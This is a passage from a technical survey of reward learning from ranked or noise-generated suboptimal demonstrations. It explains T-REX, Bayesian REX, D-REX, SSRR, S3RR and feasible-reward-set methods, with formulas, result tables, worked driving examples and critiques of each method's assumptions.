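Here ε is the largest error in the inferred reward for any state, and ε_Φ is the largest difference in any feature's expected total between the learned policy and the best policy. With ε = 0.01 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the last term is 2. Poor demonstrations make the condition easier to meet because they increase the left side. But a small ε_Φ means that the learned policy already behaves much like the best one, and the theorem doesn't explain how a learner could reach such a policy from a ranking of poor attempts.

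### T-REX

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), which works as follows:

1. Someone ranks a set of trajectories from worst to best. The method uses only the states in each trajectory, so it doesn't need to know the demonstrator's actions.
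2. The program repeatedly picks two trajectories and cuts a segment of equal length from each. It labels the segment from the higher-ranked trajectory as the better one.
3. A neural network assigns a reward to each state. Training adjusts the network so that the better segment in each pair tends to get the higher total.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy to maximize the learned reward.

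The third step minimizes the pairwise ranking loss,

L = −Σ log [exp(r̂(B)) / (exp(r̂(A)) + exp(r̂(B)))],

where r̂ is the total reward that the network gives to a segment, and the sum runs over pairs in which B has the better label. If the network scores B higher by 3, the pair adds 0.05 to the loss. If it scores B lower by 3, the pair adds 3.05.

Cutting demonstrations into segments turns a dozen of them into thousands of training pairs, but some of the labels are wrong, because the driver's 40-minute trip may include a traffic jam and the 60-minute trip a stretch of empty road. For most of the video games they tested, Brown and colleagues also required the segment from the better demonstration to start no earlier than the segment from the worse one. They say this encourages rewards that increase as the game progresses.

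The demonstrations came mostly from artificial agents saved early in training and ranked by true reward. In one set of tests, three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, had to run forward. With the worst demonstrations, HalfCheetah learned to run a distance of 46.9, compared with 12.5 in the best demonstration and 199.1 after training on the true reward. For Hopper, the figures were 15.1, 3.7 and 15.9. But Ant reached only 7.3 after learning from demonstrations that reached 54.6.

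The other tests used eight Atari games with 12 demonstrations each. The learned policies beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. The last two columns of the table show a second test, in which crowdworkers ranked the same demonstrations.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, correct ranking | T-REX, crowdworkers' ranking | Crowdworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
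| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

Each T-REX score is the best of three training runs, which overstates the method's typical performance. A high score also doesn't prove that the learned reward is accurate. In Q\*bert, the learned reward predicted the true score poorly when play was better than the demonstrations. The policy did well because it found a repeatable trick that wasn't in any demonstration, luring an enemy off the edge of the board.

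Brown and colleagues also used recordings of novices playing five games, again ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best novice in three of them, including Video Pinball, where it scored 20,000 and the best novice scored 4,210. In Montezuma's Revenge, a maze game, T-REX scored 0 and the best novice scored 2,600.

### Bayesian REX

T-REX produces a single reward and no measure of confidence. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, use the same comparisons to compute a reward posterior. Their method, Bayesian REX, gives a candidate reward R the likelihood

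P(ranking|R) = Π exp(βR(τ_better)) / [exp(βR(τ_better)) + exp(βR(τ_worse))],

where R(τ) is the return of trajectory τ and the product runs over all ranked pairs.

This takes much less computation than the likelihood in ordinary Bayesian IRL, which needs the optimal Q-values for every candidate reward. In an Atari game, that would take more than ten hours of training per candidate. Bayesian REX needs only the return of each demonstration. It first trains a network to summarize the game screen as 64 features, then treats the reward as a weighted sum of them. It can add up each demonstration's features once and store the totals, so testing another set of weights takes only a few multiplications. Drawing 100,000 samples from the posterior took about five minutes on a laptop.

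Brown and colleagues compared the two methods directly on 100 random 6-by-6 grids, where ordinary Bayesian IRL is practical. The table shows the regret from acting on the posterior mean reward for different numbers of trajectories.

| Method and data | 2 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian REX, ranked random trajectories | 1.796 | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian IRL, random trajectories without the ranking | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.158 |
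| Bayesian IRL, optimal demonstrations | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.006 |

Bayesian REX received a perfect ranking that Bayesian IRL didn't use, which helps explain the large gap between 0.006 and 3.158. Bayesian IRL also assumed β̂ = 50, so it treated random moves as nearly perfect choices. With the correct value, β̂ = 0, it would have avoided false conclusions but learned nothing about the reward, because all the information was in the ranking.

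The bottom row is a better measure of what rankings can do. Ten ranked random walks were about as useful as ten perfect demonstrations. In another test, Brown and colleagues gave a version of Bayesian IRL part of the ranking information by labeling each of 20 trajectories as good or bad. Its regret fell to 0.843 at best, still far above the 0.006 that Bayesian REX achieved with the full ranking.

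When all the demonstrations were optimal and nobody had ranked them, Bayesian IRL did better. Bayesian REX had to create its own comparisons by assuming that random trajectories were worse than the demonstrations, and with 30 demonstrations its regret was 0.034 instead of 0.006. (Brown, Goo and Niekum develop this idea further, producing rankings without a person by adding noise to a policy.)

### When the ranking is wrong

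Both methods avoid a noise model of the demonstrator but need one for the person who ranks. The pairwise ranking loss is the Boltzmann model of a choice between two trajectories, so it assumes that a ranker rarely misorders trajectories that differ a lot in return.

A wrong noise level should matter less for T-REX than for Bayesian REX. The network in T-REX can scale its rewards up or down to compensate, whereas in the Atari games Bayesian REX fixes the length of its weight vector at 1. In the grids, β̂ = 50 implies that a ranker would put two attempts whose returns differ by 0.2 in the wrong order only once in 22,000 tries. The rankings there contained no mistakes, so the test doesn't show what effect a mistake would have had.

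The likelihood also treats every pair as a separate judgment. If a ranker mistakenly puts the worst of 12 attempts at the top, that one mistake reverses 11 pairs. When each attempt's true reward is 1 higher than the next best attempt's and β̂ = 1, these reversals divide the likelihood of the true reward by e⁶⁶. Reversing only the comparison between the worst attempt and the best would divide it by e¹¹.

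Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on wrong rankings by repeatedly swapping adjacent demonstrations in the correct ranking for Hopper. The method performed well until about 15 percent of all pairs were in the wrong order. This is a fairly easy test, because the swaps mostly misorder demonstrations of similar quality, which is the kind of error the Boltzmann model predicts.

In a harder test, six crowdworkers compared each pair of videos, and T-REX learned from the majority answer. It still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. But the crowdworkers' accuracy doesn't predict the results well. T-REX did as well as before in Beam Rider, where 63 percent of the labels were correct, and much worse in Pong, where 80 percent were. The results probably depend as much on which pairs people get wrong as on how many.

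Brown and colleagues also ranked the robots' demonstrations by when the agent produced them during training, assuming that later attempts are better. With the worst demonstrations, this ranking raised the distance HalfCheetah ran from 46.9 to 51.4 but lowered Hopper's from 15.1 to 10.7. So a demonstrator who is still learning misleads a learner that assumes a fixed policy, but can help one that expects improvement.

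Mistakes that depend on what the ranker sees are more worrying. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated labels whose errors were related to features of the behavior, the similarity of the two trajectories or the difference in their returns. A leading method for handling noisy labels performed much worse in some of these settings, and a method with no protection against noise outperformed it in most settings. Language models made similar errors when they supplied the labels.

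A likely reason is that methods for removing noise detect labels that conflict with the rest. For example, a passenger who cares only about arriving early might still always mark down trips with sharp turns. Those labels are consistent with one another, so a learner can fit them by inferring that the passenger dislikes turns, and may then discard the correct labels as errors.

Some methods don't use the logistic formula. Kim and colleagues describe comparisons as additional linear constraints on the set of possible rewards. If the learner enforces these constraints strictly, one wrong comparison can exclude the true reward.

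In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) ask people to rate each trajectory separately, for example as bad (0), neutral (1) or good (2). Their method, R4, draws one trajectory from each class, ranks the three by predicted return and calculates the average squared difference between rank and rating. If trajectories rated 1, 2 and 0 get predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. During training, R4 uses smoothed ranks so that small changes in the reward change the loss.

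Kharyal and colleagues prove that the rewards with the lowest R4 loss are exactly those that put the classes in the right order. The proof assumes that people make no rating errors and that the true reward is among the candidates. But the loss may still limit the damage from a bad rating error, because with three classes a rank can differ from a rating by at most 2, however large the difference in return. The pairwise ranking loss has no such limit. In experiments with simulated and human ratings, R4 did at least as well as earlier methods based on ratings or comparisons. They also report that R4 beat an earlier rating method in a user study on two robot tasks, although participants varied a lot.

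### Features that go along with rank

A learner can infer the wrong reward even from a correct ranking. Suppose the driver's three trips included 5, 10 and 15 kilometers of highway, and the faster trips included more. A reward of 1 per kilometer of highway would explain the ranking as well as a reward for saving time. A policy that maximizes the highway reward would stay on the highway as long as possible. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of mistake reward confusion.

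In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied reward misidentification with simulated robots. They generated 324 trajectories of varying quality, correctly ranked all 52,326 pairs, and trained a reward network with the pairwise ranking loss. The network predicted new comparisons very well, but the policies trained on its rewards often failed.

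| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast, because high speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data. In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the person's head. In both cases, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the best one. The test comparisons didn't reveal this because they came from the same kinds of trajectory as the training data, which contained little or no such behavior.

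Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the angles of the robot's joints, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It didn't solve the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which is relevant to the task. Removing a relevant input also hurt performance. When the reward network received no information about the food, the robot moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97 to 4 percent.

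Ranking errors made the problem worse. A simulated ranker with β = 1 mislabeled only about 3 percent of pairs, and the network trained on its labels predicted new comparisons as well as one trained on perfect labels, but the resulting policies were far worse. Tien and colleagues measured how far each learned reward was from the true one in the feeding task. The reward learned from noisy labels was slightly closer than the one learned from perfect labels on the training data (0.136 against 0.165), but farther away on the states that the trained policies visited (0.164 against 0.130). So testing a learned reward on more comparisons of the same kind can make it look better than it is.

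The spread of a posterior over rewards sometimes shows that a policy's high predicted return is unreliable. Brown and colleagues tested a Beam Rider policy that does nothing, which scores 0 but keeps the game running until it times out. Better demonstrations tended to last longer, so this policy had a higher mean predicted return than every partly trained policy they compared it with. But at the 5th percentile of the posterior, its predicted return was −1,557, while the other policies' were all positive.

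The warning failed in Breakout. A policy that never releases the ball had an estimated 5th-percentile return of 1.0, while a strong policy that actually scored 401 had an estimate of −370. The strong policy looked risky because it reached parts of the game that no demonstration had. After Brown and colleagues added one game from each policy to the ranking, the estimates became −13.5 for the policy that never releases the ball and 289 for the strong policy.

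This suggests showing the ranker what the learned policy does and asking for new rankings. But Brown and colleagues only re-evaluated the same policies, so they didn't test whether a policy trained on the corrected reward would find another loophole. In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues did retrain the policy, adding comparisons with ten of its latest trajectories in each of 50 rounds. The policies still performed badly, even though the reward network continued to predict comparisons well.

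## Rankings made by adding noise to a policy

Most recorded behavior comes without a ranking, and asking people for one takes time. In the same paper as their theorems about rankings, Brown and colleagues introduced D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which produces a ranking automatically. The idea is that if a driver does better than someone who picks roads at random, adding random turns to the driver's behavior should make the trips worse, and adding more should make them worse still.

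### How D-REX works

1. A neural network learns to imitate the demonstrator's actions (behavioral cloning).
2. The program runs the cloned policy many times. At each step it replaces the action with a random one with probability ε, and it repeats this for several values of ε.
3. It ranks the resulting trajectories by noise level, with the least noisy at the top.
4. T-REX learns a reward from this ranking, using the pairwise ranking loss, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy on that reward.

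In the Atari tests, ten demonstrations yielded 100 ranked trajectories, 20 at each of five noise levels from 2 to 100 percent. The learner infers that something is good if it becomes rarer as the noise increases, bad if it becomes more common, and irrelevant if its frequency doesn't change.

The paper's theorem about beating the average demonstration requires an accurate reward but doesn't show that a noise ranking can provide one. For that, D-REX also relies on the cloned policy being better than random and performing worse as noise increases.

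Brown and colleagues support the second condition with a short derivation. Suppose the cloned policy takes the best of A actions with probability q. With noise, the probability of a mistake is

p(ε) = (1 − q)(1 − ε) + ε(A − 1)/A.

This rises with ε whenever the policy picks the best action more often than chance (q > 1/A). But the derivation assumes that q is the same in every state, and it counts mistakes without weighting them by how much reward each one loses. Brown and colleagues also give an upper limit on the loss when one mistake leads to others, but the loss doesn't have to rise with the noise just because the limit does.

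In their experiments, the average return of cloned policies did fall almost steadily with noise. The demonstrators were partly trained artificial agents, not people.

### Results

The table compares D-REX with the demonstrations, the cloned policy, and a policy trained on a reward of 1 for every time step it survives.

| Task | Best demonstration | Cloned policy | D-REX | Reward for survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
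| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | −116 | 973 | not tested |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in every task except Pong. These results are from the best of three training runs, and Hopper's score varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 1,574. In Q\*bert, the policy exploited a known loophole in the game.

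Agents trained on the reward for survival, which uses no demonstrations, also beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert. Some of D-REX's gain in those games may therefore come from learning that longer games are better. This can't explain the results in Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can survive by doing nothing.

The ranking wasn't fully automatic either. For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues added four trajectories of a player doing nothing and ranked them last. Without these, the learned reward was often slightly positive for just staying alive, and the trained policy sometimes stayed at the start screen, collecting that reward.

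### A bad habit that noise breaks

Suppose a driver starts on a slow road with ten exits to a fast one. Taking any exit would save 20 minutes, but the driver takes none of them because they wrongly believe the fast road is closed. The driver later reaches ten forks, where a wrong turn would add 6 minutes, and picks the better of two roads at each one.

A program clones this driver and adds noise. A random action takes an exit, or a wrong turn, half the time. The average delay in minutes, compared with the best possible trip, is

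20(1 − ε/2)¹⁰ + 30ε.

The first term shrinks quickly because a single random exit is enough to break the habit. At D-REX's five Atari noise levels, this gives:

| Noise level | 2% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips that never leave the slow road | 90% | 26% | 6% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Average delay (minutes) | 18.7 | 12.8 | 16.1 | 22.7 | 30.0 |

The driver is better than random, but trips with 25 or 50 percent noise are faster on average than trips with 2 percent. D-REX ranks the 2 percent trips higher.

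The inferred reward depends on which features the learner can use. If the reward can depend only on the length of the delay, the correctly ordered noise levels outweigh the others, so the learner infers that delay is bad and its policy takes the first exit. But if the reward can also depend on which road the driver is on, the learner gives the slow road a positive reward, because staying on it indicates a trip with little noise. The learned policy then keeps the habit, and regret is 20 minutes per trip.

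The slow road would still get a positive reward even if the noise ranking were correct. If each wrong turn lost 25 minutes instead of 6, more noise would always make the average trip slower, as D-REX assumes, but the least noisy trips would still be the ones that stay on the slow road. D-REX assumes that noise lowers the total return, but the learner uses the ranking to judge each feature separately.

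Brown and colleagues encountered a mild version of this problem. In most of the Atari games, cloned policies without any random actions often got stuck. In Breakout, for example, they could fail to release a new ball after losing one. Brown and colleagues therefore set the lowest noise level to 2 percent instead of zero.

### Fitting a curve to the noise

D-REX's labels record which of two trajectories had less noise, but not how much less. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, consider this a serious flaw. They take one trajectory at each of three noise levels and hold the inferred returns of the least noisy (r₁) and the noisiest (r₃) fixed. The pairwise ranking loss is then lowest when the middle one has

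r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2.

Noise levels of 0, 50 and 100 percent give the same result as levels of 0, 1 and 100 percent, even though 1 percent noise should hardly matter.

This argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that each return can be set independently. But D-REX assigns rewards to states, and trajectories with 0 and 1 percent noise mostly pass through similar states. The even spacing also disappears with more trajectories. With four trajectories and outer gaps of 1 between returns, the loss is lowest when the middle gap is about 1.45.

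Chen and colleagues also measured how noise affected well-trained agents in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks. The relationship varied between tasks, but an S-shaped curve fitted all of them:

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀,

where η is the noise level and the other four letters are adjustable. The average R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.996 for this curve and 0.812 for the relationship that they attribute to D-REX. Four adjustable numbers make a good fit easier, and well-trained agents have few bad habits for noise to break. The curve also can't fit the driver above, whose trips get faster and then slower as the noise increases, because an S-curve only rises or only falls.

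Their method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), needs a rough reward to start from, since it can't observe the true one. It gets this from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). AIRL trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator and a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the two. The discriminator contains a reward function f:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / [exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)].

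SSRR adds noise to AIRL's policy, scores the noisy trajectories with f, and fits the S-curve to the scores. It then trains a new reward, R_θ, to make each trajectory's total match the height of the curve at its noise level:

L = E[(Σ_t R_θ(s_t,a_t) − σ(η))²].

The curve smooths out errors in the individual scores, and the new reward depends on the amount of noise as well as its order.

AIRL's reward can be unreliable for very noisy trajectories, because the discriminator trains on the behavior of a policy without added noise. Chen and colleagues therefore developed Noisy-AIRL, which also adds noise during this training. The noise changes how often the policy takes each action, so Noisy-AIRL corrects for this by weighting each of the policy's actions by its probability without noise divided by its probability with noise.

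The table compares both ways of learning a reward on trajectories from different sources. It shows the average correlation between the learned and true rewards over five trials.

| Task | D-REX, cloned policy | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL | SSRR, cloned policy | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.883 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | 0.880 | −0.050 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.199 | 0.649 | 0.970 |

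On Hopper, nearly all of the improvement came from better trajectories, and D-REX benefited from them almost as much as SSRR did. On Ant, only the combination of SSRR and Noisy-AIRL worked well.

Policies trained on SSRR's rewards scored 2,853 on HalfCheetah, 3,298 on Hopper and 3,944 on Ant, compared with 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185 for D-REX. The best demonstrations scored between 1,085 and 1,253. For both methods, Chen and colleagues made five attempts and picked the reward that correlated best with the true one, which someone who didn't know the true reward couldn't do.

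A robot arm also learned a topspin stroke in table tennis from five mediocre demonstrations. The SSRR policy succeeded 75 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the AIRL policy. The SSRR policy's successful shots were 32 percent faster than the demonstrations.

SSRR can still mistake a habit for a preference, because its initial scores come from AIRL. Once AIRL's policy matches the demonstrator, the best possible discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, which requires f(s,a) = log π(a|s). An action that the demonstrator takes 99 percent of the time then gets a reward of −0.01, and one taken 1 percent of the time gets −4.6. This inverts the Boltzmann model by treating common actions as good ones. Each exit from the slow road would lower the driver's score, so scores would fall as noise increased even though the trips got faster.

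### Systematic degradation

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, raise two objections to adding noise. First, its effect depends on timing, since random actions matter little while a robot is idle but a lot during a maneuver. Second, random behavior isn't the worst possible. A simulated cheetah that acts at random stays roughly where it is, while one that runs backward does worse. Noisy trajectories may not include any running backward.

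Their alternative, S3RR, trains several AIRL policies with handicaps of different sizes. The handicap is fewer demonstrations, smaller networks, or a penalty on large network weights that forces many of them toward zero. S3RR uses the size of the handicap where SSRR uses the noise level.

| Method | HalfCheetah: correlation | HalfCheetah: policy score | Ant: correlation | Ant: policy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
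| S3RR, fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| S3RR, smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| S3RR, weight penalty | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| SSRR with Noisy-AIRL | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |

The best demonstrations scored 1,246 on HalfCheetah and 1,559 on Ant. Two versions of S3RR did far better than that on HalfCheetah, but all three did worse than the average demonstration on Ant. (The scores for SSRR match those in the 2020 paper, which used different demonstrations, so the comparison is only approximate.)

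A policy can perform badly even when the correlation is high. With fewer demonstrations, the correlation was above 0.93 on both tasks, but both policies did worse than the average demonstration. A larger handicap also doesn't always produce worse behavior. Chen and colleagues report that a policy performed well with penalties of 1 and 100 but acted randomly with a penalty of 10. They doubt that any single way of degrading behavior suits every task.

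### Generated rankings in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods still generate bad examples, but many rank them by something other than the amount of noise. Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025), in *SPLASH!*, start with D-REX's noise ranking for a game of capture the flag between teams of boats, then discard every pair in which the noisier trajectory had the better score or outcome. They also object that SSRR's user has to choose the curve's shape in advance. On unseen games, their learned reward followed the true score more closely than D-REX's did. But the real boats they tested used a policy cloned from human players, so the test doesn't show that the learned reward can train a good policy.

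*SOLE-R1* (2026) adds random deviations to expert demonstrations of simulated robot tasks and uses the simulator to measure how much progress each trajectory makes. *DenseReward* (2026) disturbs specific stages of a task to produce particular failures, such as a collision or a dropped object. After a collision, for example, the reward it assigns starts to fall. *PROF* (2025) uses noise to help choose between reward functions written by a language model, favoring those that score expert demonstrations above noisy copies. It never changes the last step of a trajectory, because noise there could turn a failure into a success.

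Other methods need no random actions. *ReWiND* (2025) plays part of a successful video backward, so that a robot picking up a cup seems to drop it. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) combine such videos with two other kinds of comparison: expert demonstrations against failures, and videos of the right task against videos of the wrong one. They trained a reward model on more than a million trajectories and report that robots using it succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as robots using the best alternative. But the training also assumes that progress rises steadily from the start of an expert demonstration to the end, so a driver's needless detour would count as progress.

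For language models, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) ranks answers by the size of the model that wrote them, much as S3RR ranks trajectories by the size of the network. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, preferred the answer of a model with 3 billion parameters to that of one with 1.5 billion 80.5 percent of the time. Training on GPT-4o's choices and training on the rankings by size gave similar results on most tests. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found that in mathematical reasoning, ranking by size improved a model about as much as comparisons based on checked answers. But if the larger model makes some mistake more often than the smaller one, training on these rankings would reinforce that mistake.

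Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, use differences between real demonstrators instead of generating worse behavior. They assume that everyone mixes the same good policy and the same bad policy in different proportions. Their method learns to predict which person an action came from, and uses those predictions to estimate how likely the action is to belong to the good policy. It needs at least one answer from an expert to determine which policy is the good one. A habit that all the demonstrators share to the same degree doesn't help identify anyone, so the method can't determine whether it is a mistake.

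### Where the noise model returns

D-REX doesn't need a value of β for the demonstrator. Suppose a driver's mistakes are independent and the better road is always the more common choice. With enough data, a cloned policy that takes the most common action at each fork leaves out the mistakes, whether the driver errs 5 or 30 percent of the time. Methods that assume a fixed β̂ need a different value for each error rate.

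D-REX instead assumes that the demonstrator is better than random. Like a positive β in the Boltzmann model, this assumption rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational driver. But when the learner applies the assumption to each feature, it tends to treat anything the demonstrator does reliably as good. It can therefore mistake a systematic error for a preference, as the Boltzmann model can.

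The pairwise ranking loss also uses the Boltzmann formula, although the labels come from the noise level rather than a person's judgment. Under this formula, large ranking errors should be rare, but in the slow-road example, a trip with 25 percent noise is faster than one with 2 percent about two-thirds of the time, usually by 8 minutes or more. Kim and colleagues construct ranked data for which the truly best policy falls short by a fixed amount under every reward that minimizes this loss. They extend the result to D-REX because it uses the same loss, but sharing a loss doesn't show that adding noise to a cloned policy would produce such data.

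A score or a simulator's measure of progress can be used to correct the labels without a model of the demonstrator's errors. But someone has to supply that measure, and it already contains part of the reward the learner is trying to infer.

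## Using only a bound on how suboptimal people are

Nobody may be able to score a person's behavior or describe how that person errs, but someone may know roughly how good the person is at the task. Kim and colleagues use only this knowledge. For each demonstrator, their method needs a number ε, the most reward that the person could be losing compared with the best possible policy. It keeps every reward under which the person's loss is at most ε, then keeps only the rewards that pass this test for all demonstrators. These form the feasible reward set:

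F = {r : max_π J_r(π) − J_r(π_k) ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k}.

Here π_k is demonstrator k's policy, and J_r(π) is the average reward per step from following π, with earlier steps counting more. As before, rewards are nonnegative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs.

The constraint contains no β, and it doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution or on whether the errors are independent. A driver who wrongly believes for a year that the bridge is closed repeats the same mistake hundreds of times, but the constraint depends only on the average loss.

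The learner doesn't have to try every policy to find the maximum. A reward r is in the set exactly when there are numbers v(s), one for each state, such that

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] for every state and action, and

(1 − γ)E[v(s₀)] − J_r(π_k) ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator.

The first line makes v(s) an upper limit on the return any policy can achieve from state s. The second requires each demonstrator's return to be within ε_k of that limit, averaged over starting states s₀. Both constraints are linear in r and v, so a standard linear-programming solver can search the set.

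### Three drivers and two roads

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal share a reward and choose between a town road and a ring road. The town road is really worth 0.8 and the ring road 0.2, so the difference d is 0.6. The learner knows how often each driver takes each road, and has a bound on each driver's loss. If a driver takes the town road with probability p, the loss is (1 − p)d when the town road is better and −pd when the ring road is. The constraint is therefore

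−ε/p ≤ d ≤ ε/(1 − p).

| Driver | Takes the town road | True loss | Bound ε | Allowed values of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.11 to 1 |
| Ben | 50% | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.70 to 0.70 |
| Cal | 20% | 0.48 | 0.50 | −1 to 0.625 |
| All three | | | | −0.11 to 0.625 |

Ann's choices limit how much better the ring road can be. Cal is the worst driver, but his choices are still useful because they limit how much better the town road can be.

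If someone sets Ben's bound at 0.2 instead of 0.35, d can't exceed 0.4, which excludes the true reward. More data about the other drivers can't restore it. The method treats a loss just above the bound as conclusive evidence against a reward, and a loss just below it as no evidence. Bounds that are too high may not exclude any rewards. With bounds of 0.9 for Ann, 0.5 for Ben and 0.8 for Cal, every value of d from −1 to 1 remains possible.

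### What the bounds leave open

Even with correct bounds, the set in the table includes rewards under which the ring road is better. Mixing any reward, right or wrong, with a constant reward shrinks every loss without changing how the reward ranks policies. If every ε is above zero, a mixture with enough of the constant reward satisfies all the bounds. The set therefore contains a reward for every possible ranking of policies, however many demonstrators there are, and the bounds limit only the size of the differences between policies.

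Kim and colleagues measure how well the set recovers the right rewards by its gap, the most that the truly best policy could lose under any reward in the set. In the example, the gap is 0.11, because always taking the town road would lose that much if d were −0.11. They prove two limits on the gap, both of which hold only if the bounds are correct.

One limit on the gap is ε plus the total difference between the shares of time that a demonstrator and the best policy spend on each state-action pair. For Ann, this is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The limit also holds for averages of several demonstrators, whose mistakes may partly cancel.

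The other limit doesn't require anyone to be nearly optimal. Let r̃ be a wrong reward, under which the truly best policy π\* loses more than δ. Demonstrator k's loss under r̃ is

(loss of π\*) + (lead of π\* over demonstrator k).

If the lead is at least ε_k − δ, the sum exceeds ε_k and the learner can discard r̃. To guarantee a large enough lead, Kim and colleagues require that demonstrator k's loss be within δ of the bound under some reward that makes π\* optimal, and that the lead be even larger under r̃. If some demonstrator meets this condition for every such r̃, the gap is at most δ.

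This condition can't hold with only two roads for any useful δ, because a reward that favors the ring road always reduces the town road's lead. It can hold with more options. Suppose a driver always takes a bad third road. A reward that makes the ring road slightly better than the town road, but both far better than the third road, could raise this driver's loss above the bound.

Kim and colleagues describe their conditions as allowing exact recovery, meaning a gap of zero. The dilution argument shows that this requires at least one demonstrator whose bound ε is 0, and who is therefore optimal if the bound is correct.

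They also show that another demonstrator shrinks the set of possible rewards exactly when the new person would lose more than ε under some reward still in it. This is certain if ε is below α/N, where N is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators tried and α is the share of time the new person spends on other pairs. The proof uses a reward that assigns the same positive value to every pair the earlier demonstrators tried and zero to all others, much like the absurd reward in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. This reward stays in the set until someone competent does something different.

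### Adding an optimal demonstrator or a comparison

An earlier result by Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumes that the learner also observes an optimal demonstrator. That person's choices show which action is best, and the others limit how much worse the alternatives can be. In their two-action example, the optimal expert takes A₁ and another expert, who loses at most ξ, takes A₂. The feasible rewards satisfy

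0 ≤ r(A₁) − r(A₂) ≤ ξ.

If each reward can be anything from 0 to 1, a bound of ξ = 0.5 removes a quarter of the rewards that the optimal expert's behavior alone would allow. A suboptimal expert adds information only by taking actions that the optimal one avoids. Poiani and colleagues also show that estimating this smaller set of rewards can require much more data, especially if the suboptimal experts rarely take some actions.

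Comparing two people can show which road the reward favors, even if no demonstrator is optimal. Kim and colleagues allow the constraint that one person outperforms another by at least some margin. Suppose Ann is known to earn at least 0.2 more than Cal. Then 0.7d ≥ 0.2, so d is at least about 0.29 and every remaining reward favors the town road.

### How a fixed β fails

Kim and colleagues also use two actions in their counterexample to a version of maximum-entropy IRL that fixes each demonstrator's β in advance based on that person's ε. Suppose Ann has β = 5, while a group of poor drivers with ε = 1 have β = 0.1 and always take the ring road. For any positive β, the Boltzmann model assumes that people take the better road more than half the time. Each poor driver therefore counts as weak evidence for the ring road, and with more than 40 of them, the most likely reward favors it. Giving the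 poor drivers a smaller positive β only increases the number needed.

The feasible set doesn't have this problem. A bound of ε = 1 excludes nothing, so the set depends only on Ann's behavior, and d stays above −0.11 no matter how many poor drivers there are.

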